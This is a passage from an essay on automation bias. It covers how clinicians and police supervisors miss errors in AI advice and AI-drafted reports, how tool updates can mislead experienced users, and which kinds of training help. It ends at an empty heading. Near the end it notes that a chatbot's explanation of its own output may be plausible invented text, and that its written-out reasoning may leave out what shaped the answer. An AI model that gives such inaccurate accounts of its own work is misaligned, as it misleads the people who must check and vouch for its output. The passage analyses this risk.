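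The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. If only ten of the doctor's 60 cases were complicated, ten clean uses on those cases are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, even if the doctor notices every error. Rare but serious errors are even harder to rule out. To show that a tool makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 uses, a doctor who notices every error would need about 3,000 clean uses. At two uses per working day, that takes about six years, and the tool is very unlikely to stay the same for that long.

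### When an update makes good knowledge wrong

The count starts over after an update, because outputs from the old version can't be used to set a limit on the new version's error rate. A newer version isn't always better, as the guessing rates in the previous section showed.

Even an update that makes a tool more accurate can make its users less accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, using an online task in which people made decisions with advice from a simulated AI and learned from experience when it was wrong. When an update raised the AI's accuracy but introduced errors in new places, the combined performance of person and AI could fall. They measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

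$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. An experienced user has learned to recognise the other 200 and does them correctly by hand. The new version gets 850 right, but only 720 of these are among the original 800, so its compatibility with the old version is 90%. The user still trusts the tool on the original 800 and now accepts 80 wrong answers. The tool's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the accuracy of the finished work has fallen from 100% to 92%.

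A user who had always accepted the tool's answers would have gained five points from the same update, but the user who had learned the tool's weaknesses did worse. Bansal and colleagues also tested updates on three real datasets, about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

### How wrong advice affects doctors

Medical imaging has some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers can choose images with a known diagnosis and attach wrong advice to some of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

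| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, but ten correct suggestions are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. In the images that followed, the error rate was 30%. A radiologist's answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the right grade, so some of the wrong answers may have been only one grade off.

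Bernstein and colleagues (2023) also had their radiologists read the same images without AI advice, which shows the effect of wrong advice more directly. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. On the last three occasions, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were wrong. The most worrying errors were false reports that nothing was suspicious. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the patients who needed a scan. With these false reports, they missed 33.0% if they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and 26.7% if they believed it wouldn't. Only four X-rays had this kind of error, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is large.

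*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) found a smaller effect. In the study, 28 trained pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

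The 7% figure may be low partly because the pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. It also leaves out people who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong after seeing the AI's answer, while the mammography figures include them.

These studies show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how many patients it harms. The experimenters made the AI wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten and on 13% of the X-rays, presumably far more often than a hospital would accept. A fair judgement of the tools would also count the cases where correct advice prevents a mistake, as it did for the pathologists.

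### Errors that read well

In December 2025, an AI program in Heber City, Utah, wrote a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that the officer's body camera had recorded *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, and the program had treated the film as part of the incident. A sergeant said the mistake taught the department how important it is to correct such reports.

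The error was harmless because nobody reading the report could believe it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts it with a hypothetical one-word error. Reaching "toward" a waistband is ambiguous, but reaching "into" it may mean the suspect was going for a gun. Both versions are grammatical and would fit the rest of the report. Only someone who remembered the exact movement or checked the footage could tell which was right.

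The $d$ from the earlier calculation is close to 1 for the frog and may be close to zero for the preposition. Even if a department catches every absurd error, it doesn't know how many plausible ones it has signed.

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error of the second kind from an Australian test of Draft One, which drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera for the officer to edit and approve. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were no threats. The officer caught the error, but the test used a past case, and the officer was looking for problems.

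Police officers don't always catch errors in prewritten reports. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced officers reports with planted errors, including invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, but it doesn't give the share they missed. The officers hadn't attended the incidents or been trained to edit AI text, so they had less to go on than an officer reviewing their own case. But a supervisor who approves another officer's report is in much the same position.

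In the most detailed study, *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 supervisors to assess finished police reports without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 22 years. They completed 354 evaluations, about four each. The reports came from an earlier randomised trial. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, 20 of the 80 reports had started as Draft One drafts.

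The raters did no better than chance at guessing which reports AI had drafted. They rated the AI-drafted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, but showed no clear difference in their ratings of overall quality.

The accuracy result needs some caution because it is a rating of how accurate a report seemed, not a count of errors. The researchers also looked at six ratings. If AI made no difference and the ratings were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would look statistically significant by luck. All six favoured the reports written without AI. This adds some support, but less than six independent results would, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything.

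The experienced police managers in the study approved about 22% of both kinds of report, so whatever they had sensed about accuracy made no difference to what they approved. That is less encouraging than the ACLU's interpretation, which takes the study as a sign that such managers can see through the AI's polished prose.

### Why officers may misjudge the tool

Officers can be wrong even about effects they experience directly. Fradella and White report that an earlier trial by Adams's team, covering 85 officers and 755 reports, found that Draft One saved no time. When the researchers went back to the officers, about half said it had saved them time, Adams says in an interview for RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). If regular users can't tell whether a tool makes them faster, we shouldn't expect them to know how many of its errors they overlook.

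The draft may also affect the memory that an officer would use to check it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, tested the effects of an AI-generated report about it. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract on the same question, says that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident. Two safeguards, one of which involved active review, gave only partial protection. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect might be weaker on a police officer who was there. But an officer who reads "into his waistband" in the draft the next morning might still come to remember it that way.

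In the RTI International interview, Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, say they expect officers to remember less of an incident if they review a report instead of writing it. That matters when a case comes to trial a year later. Quinn also expects people to check a new tool carefully at first and then relax as they get used to it. Both ideas are plausible, but neither man cites a study that tested them on police officers using these tools.

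### What the draft leaves out

As with legal research, checking every statement in a draft police report won't reveal what is missing. To find an omission, the reader has to work out from the incident what the report should contain, then look for it.

Some omissions are predictable. EFF, a digital rights group, says that Draft One uses only the audio from a body camera and ignores the video. If a suspect silently puts down a knife, the draft won't include it unless someone mentions it aloud. The draft contains bracketed prompts for officers to add what they saw, but officers can delete them. The officer who was there has a good chance of supplying the missing fact, but a supervisor who wasn't there has very little. In Adams's study, supervisors did rate AI-drafted reports as less complete, but they approved them as often as the others.

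People sometimes find omissions as easily as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. A physician who can compare a reply with the patient's question may notice that part of the question has no answer. Probably more important, the physicians missed at least two thirds of both kinds of error. If a doctor notices one error in four, 60 uses with no noticed errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 20%.

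Researchers who audit these tools don't agree on how common omissions are either. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write up medical visits, and compared its results with earlier audits. Omissions made up 76% of all errors in one earlier audit but a far smaller share in *One note in three*, even though its researchers searched for them specifically and flagged 1,284 possible cases. Verification confirmed only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. Part of the reason may be that an omission counts as an error only if people agree that the fact belonged in the note, whereas a fabrication is false regardless. A doctor counting a tool's omissions will have to make the same judgement.

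### Does experience help?

Experience helps people catch errors, and the evidence is clearest for experience of the work itself. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the two groups did almost equally well, so tests with a reliable tool would not have shown the value of expertise.

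Like other users, students seem to catch AI errors best in the areas where they least need the tool. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that computer engineering students most often noticed invented answers about coding and other technical topics, where they knew the material. It also cites a finding that medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and only 44% in complex cases.

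Experience with a particular tool can also help, depending on the tool and the feedback users get. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion to Bansal and colleagues' study of updates, found that people worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple, consistent pattern. Participants could see the result of each decision, so they had a fair chance to learn the pattern. A lawyer whose research tool occasionally omits a case for no visible reason has neither a simple pattern to learn nor that kind of feedback. Years in practice might help that lawyer recognise a misdescribed case, but they might learn very little about what the tool leaves out, even after using it for many months.

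### Can regular use weaken the skill?

If knowing the work is the best protection against a tool's errors, it matters whether using the tool erodes that knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

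*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, when they worked without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

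This result is worrying, but the design can't show that AI caused the fall. The researchers didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas.

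The examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. This is surprising if the AI helped them as intended. The second group of patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or tired doctors may have done worse both with and without AI. The doctors could also have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it. A comparison with similar centres that hadn't introduced AI would help to separate these explanations.

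Even if AI caused the drop in detection, three months may be too short for the doctors to have lost skill. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less actively when the AI was off, because they had got used to waiting for it to point one out. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could test this by following the same doctors through several months without AI to see whether their detection rate recovered.

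## Which kinds of training and supervised practice work?

Ordinary use seldom shows people which errors they missed, so training has to show them. Researchers have studied four approaches: general lessons about AI, statements of a tool's limits and error rates, worked examples of where it fails, and practice on cases where it sometimes fails and the trainee learns afterward when it did. The evidence is best for practice, but it comes mostly from students in a simulator, and the practice helped mainly with the kind of failure they had already encountered. Very few studies have measured whether trained users also reject more good output.

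### General lessons about AI

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

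Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

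The trial doesn't show whether the course worked, because every physician had taken it and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as many points, or the same number. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also enrolled only physicians who had already had AI training, 60 in all. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups a mixture of sound and faulty advice.

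The trial does show that 20 hours of general training, including critical evaluation, left these physicians far from immune. Medical students did somewhat better on balance in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), where 185 students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through cases with a chatbot. Diagnostic accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. This study had no comparison group without the lecture either.

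General lessons may not help much. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite work in which AI literacy tended to lower people's trust in systems whose workings they couldn't see. But general wariness doesn't help a doctor decide which three of six recommendations to doubt. Extra explanation can backfire, as it may have for the letter writers who watched the longer video. Researchers have tended to test short lessons on members of the public, as Chiang and Yin (2022) did in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, and professionals might respond differently.

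### Stated limits and error rates

More specific training teaches people when and how often a particular tool is wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Participants looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

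Beforehand, one group got only basic information about the AI. Three other groups also saw examples of its predictions. One saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. The fifth group saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The examples made no significant difference. Compared with basic information, the warning about distorted images affected how closely people's trust in each case matched the AI's performance, but only on three of the six measures of that match. Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never found out which predictions were right.

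Ventura and colleagues think the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. Which of five sets of cases a person received accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction added about 3%. But part of the sets' effect comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone trusts the AI at 70%, and it is right 60% of the time in one set and 75% in another, calibration differs between the sets even if nobody has noticed the difference in accuracy. The sets accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants also didn't accept or reject predictions, so the study has no acceptance rate or catch rate.

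*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did measure decisions, in an experiment on spotting traffic lights. Online workers saw blurred photographs of roads and an AI's prediction of whether each contained a traffic light. Everyone who used the AI got a card beforehand showing that it was right 78% of the time overall, 90% when there were more than five traffic lights and 62% when there were between one and four.

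This is more than most professionals get, but on its own it made little difference. Workers with the card and the AI were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for workers alone and 79.0% for the AI alone, and none of these differences was significant. One problem is that the card's categories are hard to use, since someone who can't tell whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't count the traffic lights in it.

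Information about errors seems more useful when it concerns the case at hand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians who had already had AI training. All diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models.

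The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. I expect the case-by-case rating accounted for most of the gain, since the benchmark figure was the same for all six recommendations. Such a cue can help during use, but it doesn't replace training. It would also fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

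### Examples of where the tool fails

Trainees can work through examples of an AI's weak spots instead of reading a list of them. A group at MIT tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), using questions about passages from Wikipedia. They built a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as soccer, and always wrong on others. Trainees answered nine questions, each on a different topic. After each question, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples, then wrote themselves a rule about when to use the AI.

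Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote the right kind of rule, such as that the AI was good at questions about musicians. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as that it was good at questions about people. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The AI was designed to have weaknesses that were simpler and more consistent than those of real tools.

In the test, trainees could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI, which was right on seven and wrong on eight. The published figures let us work out both rates, if we count handing over a question as accepting the AI's answer. Trainees handed over 55.2% of the questions, or about 8.3 each, and the AI was right on 50.7% of those:

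$$\text{acceptance rate} \approx \frac{8.3 \times 0.507}{7} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{catch rate} \approx 1 - \frac{8.3 \times 0.493}{8} \approx 49\%$$

For 50 people with no training, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of 61% and a catch rate of 61%, so the trained group caught fewer of the AI's errors. The comparison is unfair to the trained group, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding. The trained group also did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves, so the two groups' overall scores were almost equal.

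The trainees who had written good rules scored about nine points higher overall than those who hadn't, though they may simply have been more careful people. Even they often ignored their own rules. If they had followed them, they would have given the AI almost no questions that it would get wrong, at least on the topics they had studied. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the questions they gave it. Knowing where a tool is weak is evidently a separate skill from acting on that knowledge during a task.

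Mozannar and colleagues built on this work in their traffic-light experiment. They used an algorithm to find groups of images where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group in words. Trainees judged an image and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the image's group, how accurate the AI and people were on that group, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had got wrong.

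These trainees were right 82.6% of the time, 5.4 percentage points more than workers who had only the card. They also used the AI's answer for 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%, so some of the gain may have come from correcting under-reliance. The study doesn't report the acceptance rate or the catch rate.

It is less clear that the descriptions of weak spots caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback but no descriptions, on images that a different algorithm had picked, and was right 80.4% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this wasn't significantly better than the card alone. But the 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could also easily be due to chance, so most of the benefit could have come from practice and feedback.

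The same kind of training had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 74.4% with training and 75.0% without it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful. The AI was also about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, which made it harder for them to improve their results by overruling it.

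### Practice that includes failures

The clearest comparison between warning people about failures and letting them experience failures comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves, but each check took a mouse click, and they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

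All the students were explicitly warned that the aid might fail and that they should check it. In training, they dealt with ten faults. The aid detected all ten for half of the students and missed two for the other half. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how they had done.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students trained with missed alarms had also checked the system more often while the aid reported no faults, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

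The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the groups were almost equal, at 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned in training. People could therefore have picked up the same skill at work, but practice let them experience their first failure where it could do no harm. The simulator also made the failure hard to overlook for long because the readings kept getting worse, whereas a police officer who signs a report with one wrong word gets no such signal.

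On the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. 74% of the students accepted its advice, with no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught them only to watch for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't seem to watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

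The students distrusted the function that had failed them and went on trusting the other, which is the specificity that Lee and See recommend. This specificity also means that an instructor has to demonstrate every important kind of failure. For example, practice at spotting facts invented by a drafting tool might not help people notice its omissions.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulator with 88 engineering students. All the students were told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Of the students who had seen the earlier failure, 4.5% followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the rest.

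In the longer sessions, seeing an early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. These students lost trust in the aid, but regained it after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed high throughout, though the sessions took place in a laboratory and lasted only two hours. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who hadn't seen a failure, and took no longer to decide.

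Surprisingly few students followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment, given that 74% did in the other. This may be because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. If so, the result would fit the evidence that knowing the work is the best protection against a tool's errors, and trainees should learn the job before the tool.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, although five of them had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly say afterwards what the readings had been. Three said a gas flow they had just looked at was normal, when it was far too low. An employer who logs whether officers opened the video before approving a report would miss this kind of error, because the log shows only that they opened it.

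### Training without an answer key

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, but that isn't always possible. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm to help decide which cases to investigate. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that these workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. There is no simple way to score their decisions, because they have to judge whether a family needs a visit, and the algorithm predicts something else.

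*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) tested practice for this kind of work in a randomised online experiment. Novices worked through a series of cases with the algorithm's predictions, much faster than they would have encountered them on the job and with no child at risk. Their pattern of disagreement with the algorithm came to resemble that of experienced workers. They drew on the written account of each case, which the algorithm couldn't use, to explain their decisions.

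This seems sensible to teach, because a screener who knows what information the tool lacks knows where to look for reasons to overrule it. The same lesson would suit an officer whose drafting tool uses the audio but not the video. But the result shows only that novices became more like experienced workers. If those workers overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases, the novices will have learned to do the same.

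In child protection, researchers can get around this problem by measuring what happens to the children. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had access to an algorithm. A similar experiment could test training instead of access by giving every worker the tool and training only some of them.

### Did trained people reject more good output?

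Training that includes many failures might make people reject sound output too. Few of the experiments allow us to compare both the acceptance rate and the catch rate:

| Study and comparison | Participants compared | Acceptance rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: met missed alarms v warned only | 23 engineering students | Not reported | First missed alarm: 82% v 20%. Wrong diagnosis: about 26% in both groups |
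| Reichenbach and colleagues: saw an earlier failure v warned only | 88 engineering students | Not reported | 95% v 80% |
| *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*: worked examples v none | 100 online workers | 60% v 61% | 49% v 61% |
| Mozannar and colleagues: taught weak spots v card only | 100 online workers | Not reported | Not reported (overall accuracy 82.6% v 77.2%) |

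The two simulator experiments have the most encouraging catch rates but no acceptance rates. Students in the second experiment took no longer to decide after an early failure, which is indirect evidence that they hadn't become extremely suspicious. None of the participants was a professional using a tool from their own job.

### Why practice can work, and why it might not last

Practice works, when it does, because it removes the obstacles to learning on the job. Suppose a drafting tool makes an error in 5% of reports and an officer notices one error in four. The officer will notice one error in every 80 reports, and will need 1,600 reports to learn from 20 errors. An instructor can plant 20 errors in the reports a trainee reviews in one afternoon and explain each one within minutes. The trainee also learns about the errors they missed, and the instructor can calculate the share they noticed,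 which can't be worked out from a clean record at work.

The same features make practice unlike real work. A trainee who has found errors in half of the morning's reports expects one in the next, but an officer who hasn't found one in months probably doesn't. Half of the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan also contained errors, and nobody knows whether the physicians would have done better or worse if only one recommendation in fifty had been bad.

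Other demands on attention are a second threat. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both experts and novices neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Whether this contradicts the simulator experiments depends on what "prevented" means. Practice with failures made errors much less common, even though the students had other tasks to do, but two of the 44 students who had seen a failure still followed the next wrong diagnosis. Employers therefore have some evidence for expecting training to reduce errors, but not for relying on it to eliminate them.

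We know very little about how long the effect lasts. The experiments described here cover two hours at most, but a police force or hospital needs the effect to last for months. The tool may also start to fail in a way that trainees never saw in training. Because the students' learning was so specific, I expect training to help much less with a new kind of failure than with a familiar one.

### A sketch for a report-drafting tool

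The following example shows how a police force might turn these findings into supervised practice with an AI tool that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Nobody has tested the programme as a whole. It is much like the radar course, in which trainees produce the device's errors themselves and estimate a car's speed before they look at the display.

1. **Write first.** The trainee watches the footage of a closed case and writes a short account before opening the AI's draft. This gives them something to compare the draft with, and it shows the instructor what they noticed unaided.
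2. **Review a mixture of drafts.** Half of the drafts contain one planted error and half are correct. The errors include invented facts, small changes of wording, events in the wrong order and omissions, because practice with one kind may not help with another.
3. **Log every disagreement.** For each change, the trainee notes what the draft said, what the footage shows and at what time. A tick in a box marked "footage reviewed" isn't enough, since people can look at the evidence and fail to take it in.
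4. **Get the answer immediately.** The instructor shows the trainee each missed error in the footage, and also each correct statement that the trainee changed for no good reason.
5. **Take a test on new cases.** There is no feedback until the end. The instructor reports the acceptance rate and the catch rate separately, with the catch rate broken down by type of error.
6. **Retest after updates.** When the supplier changes the tool, the force runs the old test footage through the new version to see what kinds of error it now makes, then updates the cases and tests people again. It should also retest a sample of officers every few months to see whether the skill has faded.

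Writing first takes the most time of any step. If officers did it for every real report, they would lose much of the time the tool is supposed to save. In training it takes up only the trainee's time, and afterwards a force could reserve it for serious cases.

### How many planted errors does a test need?

Suppose a trainee catches 18 of 20 planted errors. It's tempting to report a catch rate of 90%, but a weaker reviewer could have been lucky and a stronger one unlucky. To find the lowest plausible catch rate, we look for the value of $p$ at which someone would catch 18 or more only 2.5% of the time:

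$$\sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.68$$

The same calculation for catching 18 or fewer errors gives the highest plausible rate, about 99%. So the trainee could be missing anywhere from almost no errors to nearly one in three. If the trainee catches 90 errors out of 100, the plausible range narrows to 82–95%.

| Result | Observed catch rate | Plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
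|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

The first row matters if the 20 errors are divided equally among four types. A trainee who catches all five omissions might still miss half of the omissions at work.

A pass mark doesn't solve the problem when the test is short. If the force requires 18 out of 20, a trainee whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 21% chance of passing, or 37% with a second attempt on fresh cases. About a third of trainees whose true rate is 90% will fail the first time. On a longer test that requires 90 out of 100, the trainee with the 80% rate has less than a 1% chance of passing.

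But a test with 100 errors would take a trainee more than 33 hours, assuming 100 drafts with one error each, 100 correct drafts, and ten minutes to review each draft. A force could instead give 20 officers ten errors each and pool the results. This would give it a reasonable estimate of how many errors its officers catch on average, which it could compare before and after training or an update, but it wouldn't show which officer was the weakest.

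The choice of planted errors also affects the result. If instructors use only errors that officers have reported from real drafts, as most naturally would, the test leaves out the kinds that nobody noticed. To find those, a second officer could check a random sample of signed reports against the footage, and the force could use whatever the first officer missed in its next test.

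## What must a professional be able to explain when an AI-assisted conclusion is challenged?

A test with planted errors can show that an officer usually catches a drafting tool's mistakes, but it can't show whether the officer caught those in a particular report. When a defence lawyer or a supervisor challenges a conclusion, the professional who signed it has to explain why anyone should believe it. Part of that explanation depends on knowledge that only other people have.

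### Who can explain what

Someone who asks "How did you reach this conclusion?" may want to know how the tool works, how well it performs on this kind of case, or what the user did with its output. Each of these questions has to go to a different person.

The maker of a breathalyser can explain how it works, down to the light that alcohol absorbs. The maker of a generative AI tool can describe how it trained the model and what the program does with a recording, but usually nobody can say exactly why the model produced one word and not another.

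A professional should rely on testing to show how well the tool performs, preferably testing by someone who doesn't work for its maker. The tests have to cover the kind of case being challenged. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in Carnegie Mellon's research, the error rate of AI-written police reports varied by product and by type of report. In one assault case, the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go to a medical facility, when the input stated that the victim had not gone and gave no reason. A police force can do some testing itself. Boulder's police department has tried a monthly audit that compares AI-drafted reports with the video.

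Only the user can explain what they gave the tool, what they checked, what they changed and why they accepted the rest. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* similarly says it should be clear who is accountable for an AI's performance and who is accountable for the use of its output.

Problems start when people give explanations that should come from someone else. Tennessee's *Sensing* test had officers vouch for accuracy checks that a laboratory had made, and an officer who tells a jury that a drafting program is "very accurate" is doing much the same. Conversely, a company can prove that its software performs well on average, but that doesn't establish that anyone read a particular report before signing it.

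### Why a chatbot can't explain itself

A user who can't remember why a report contains a certain sentence might ask the chatbot that wrote it, and will probably get a clear, sensible reply. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne points out that this explanation may itself be generated text rather than a reliable record of how the chatbot produced the original answer.

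The chatbot writes its explanation the same way it wrote the sentence. It can draw on the conversation so far, but it doesn't have a log of the calculation that produced each word. Suppose a program transcribed "he had a wife" as "he had a knife". If the user asks why the draft mentions a knife, the program may answer that the man was armed according to the recording. That answer adds no evidence, because it relies on the same faulty transcript. In a new conversation without the transcript, the program would have even less information but might still give a reason.

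The chatbot's reply can't replace the maker's explanation, since a model doesn't necessarily have accurate information about its own design. Any error rate it gives is a measurement only if it comes from someone's test. It also has no record of whether the officer watched the video. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which is better than an explanation produced weeks later, but this text may leave out things that affected the answer.

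Asking a chatbot where a statement came from can still be useful if the reply directs the user to a page or a moment in the recording, because the user can then rely on the source itself. A saved conversation is also good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of why it wrote it.

### The statement that was meant to make a judge weep

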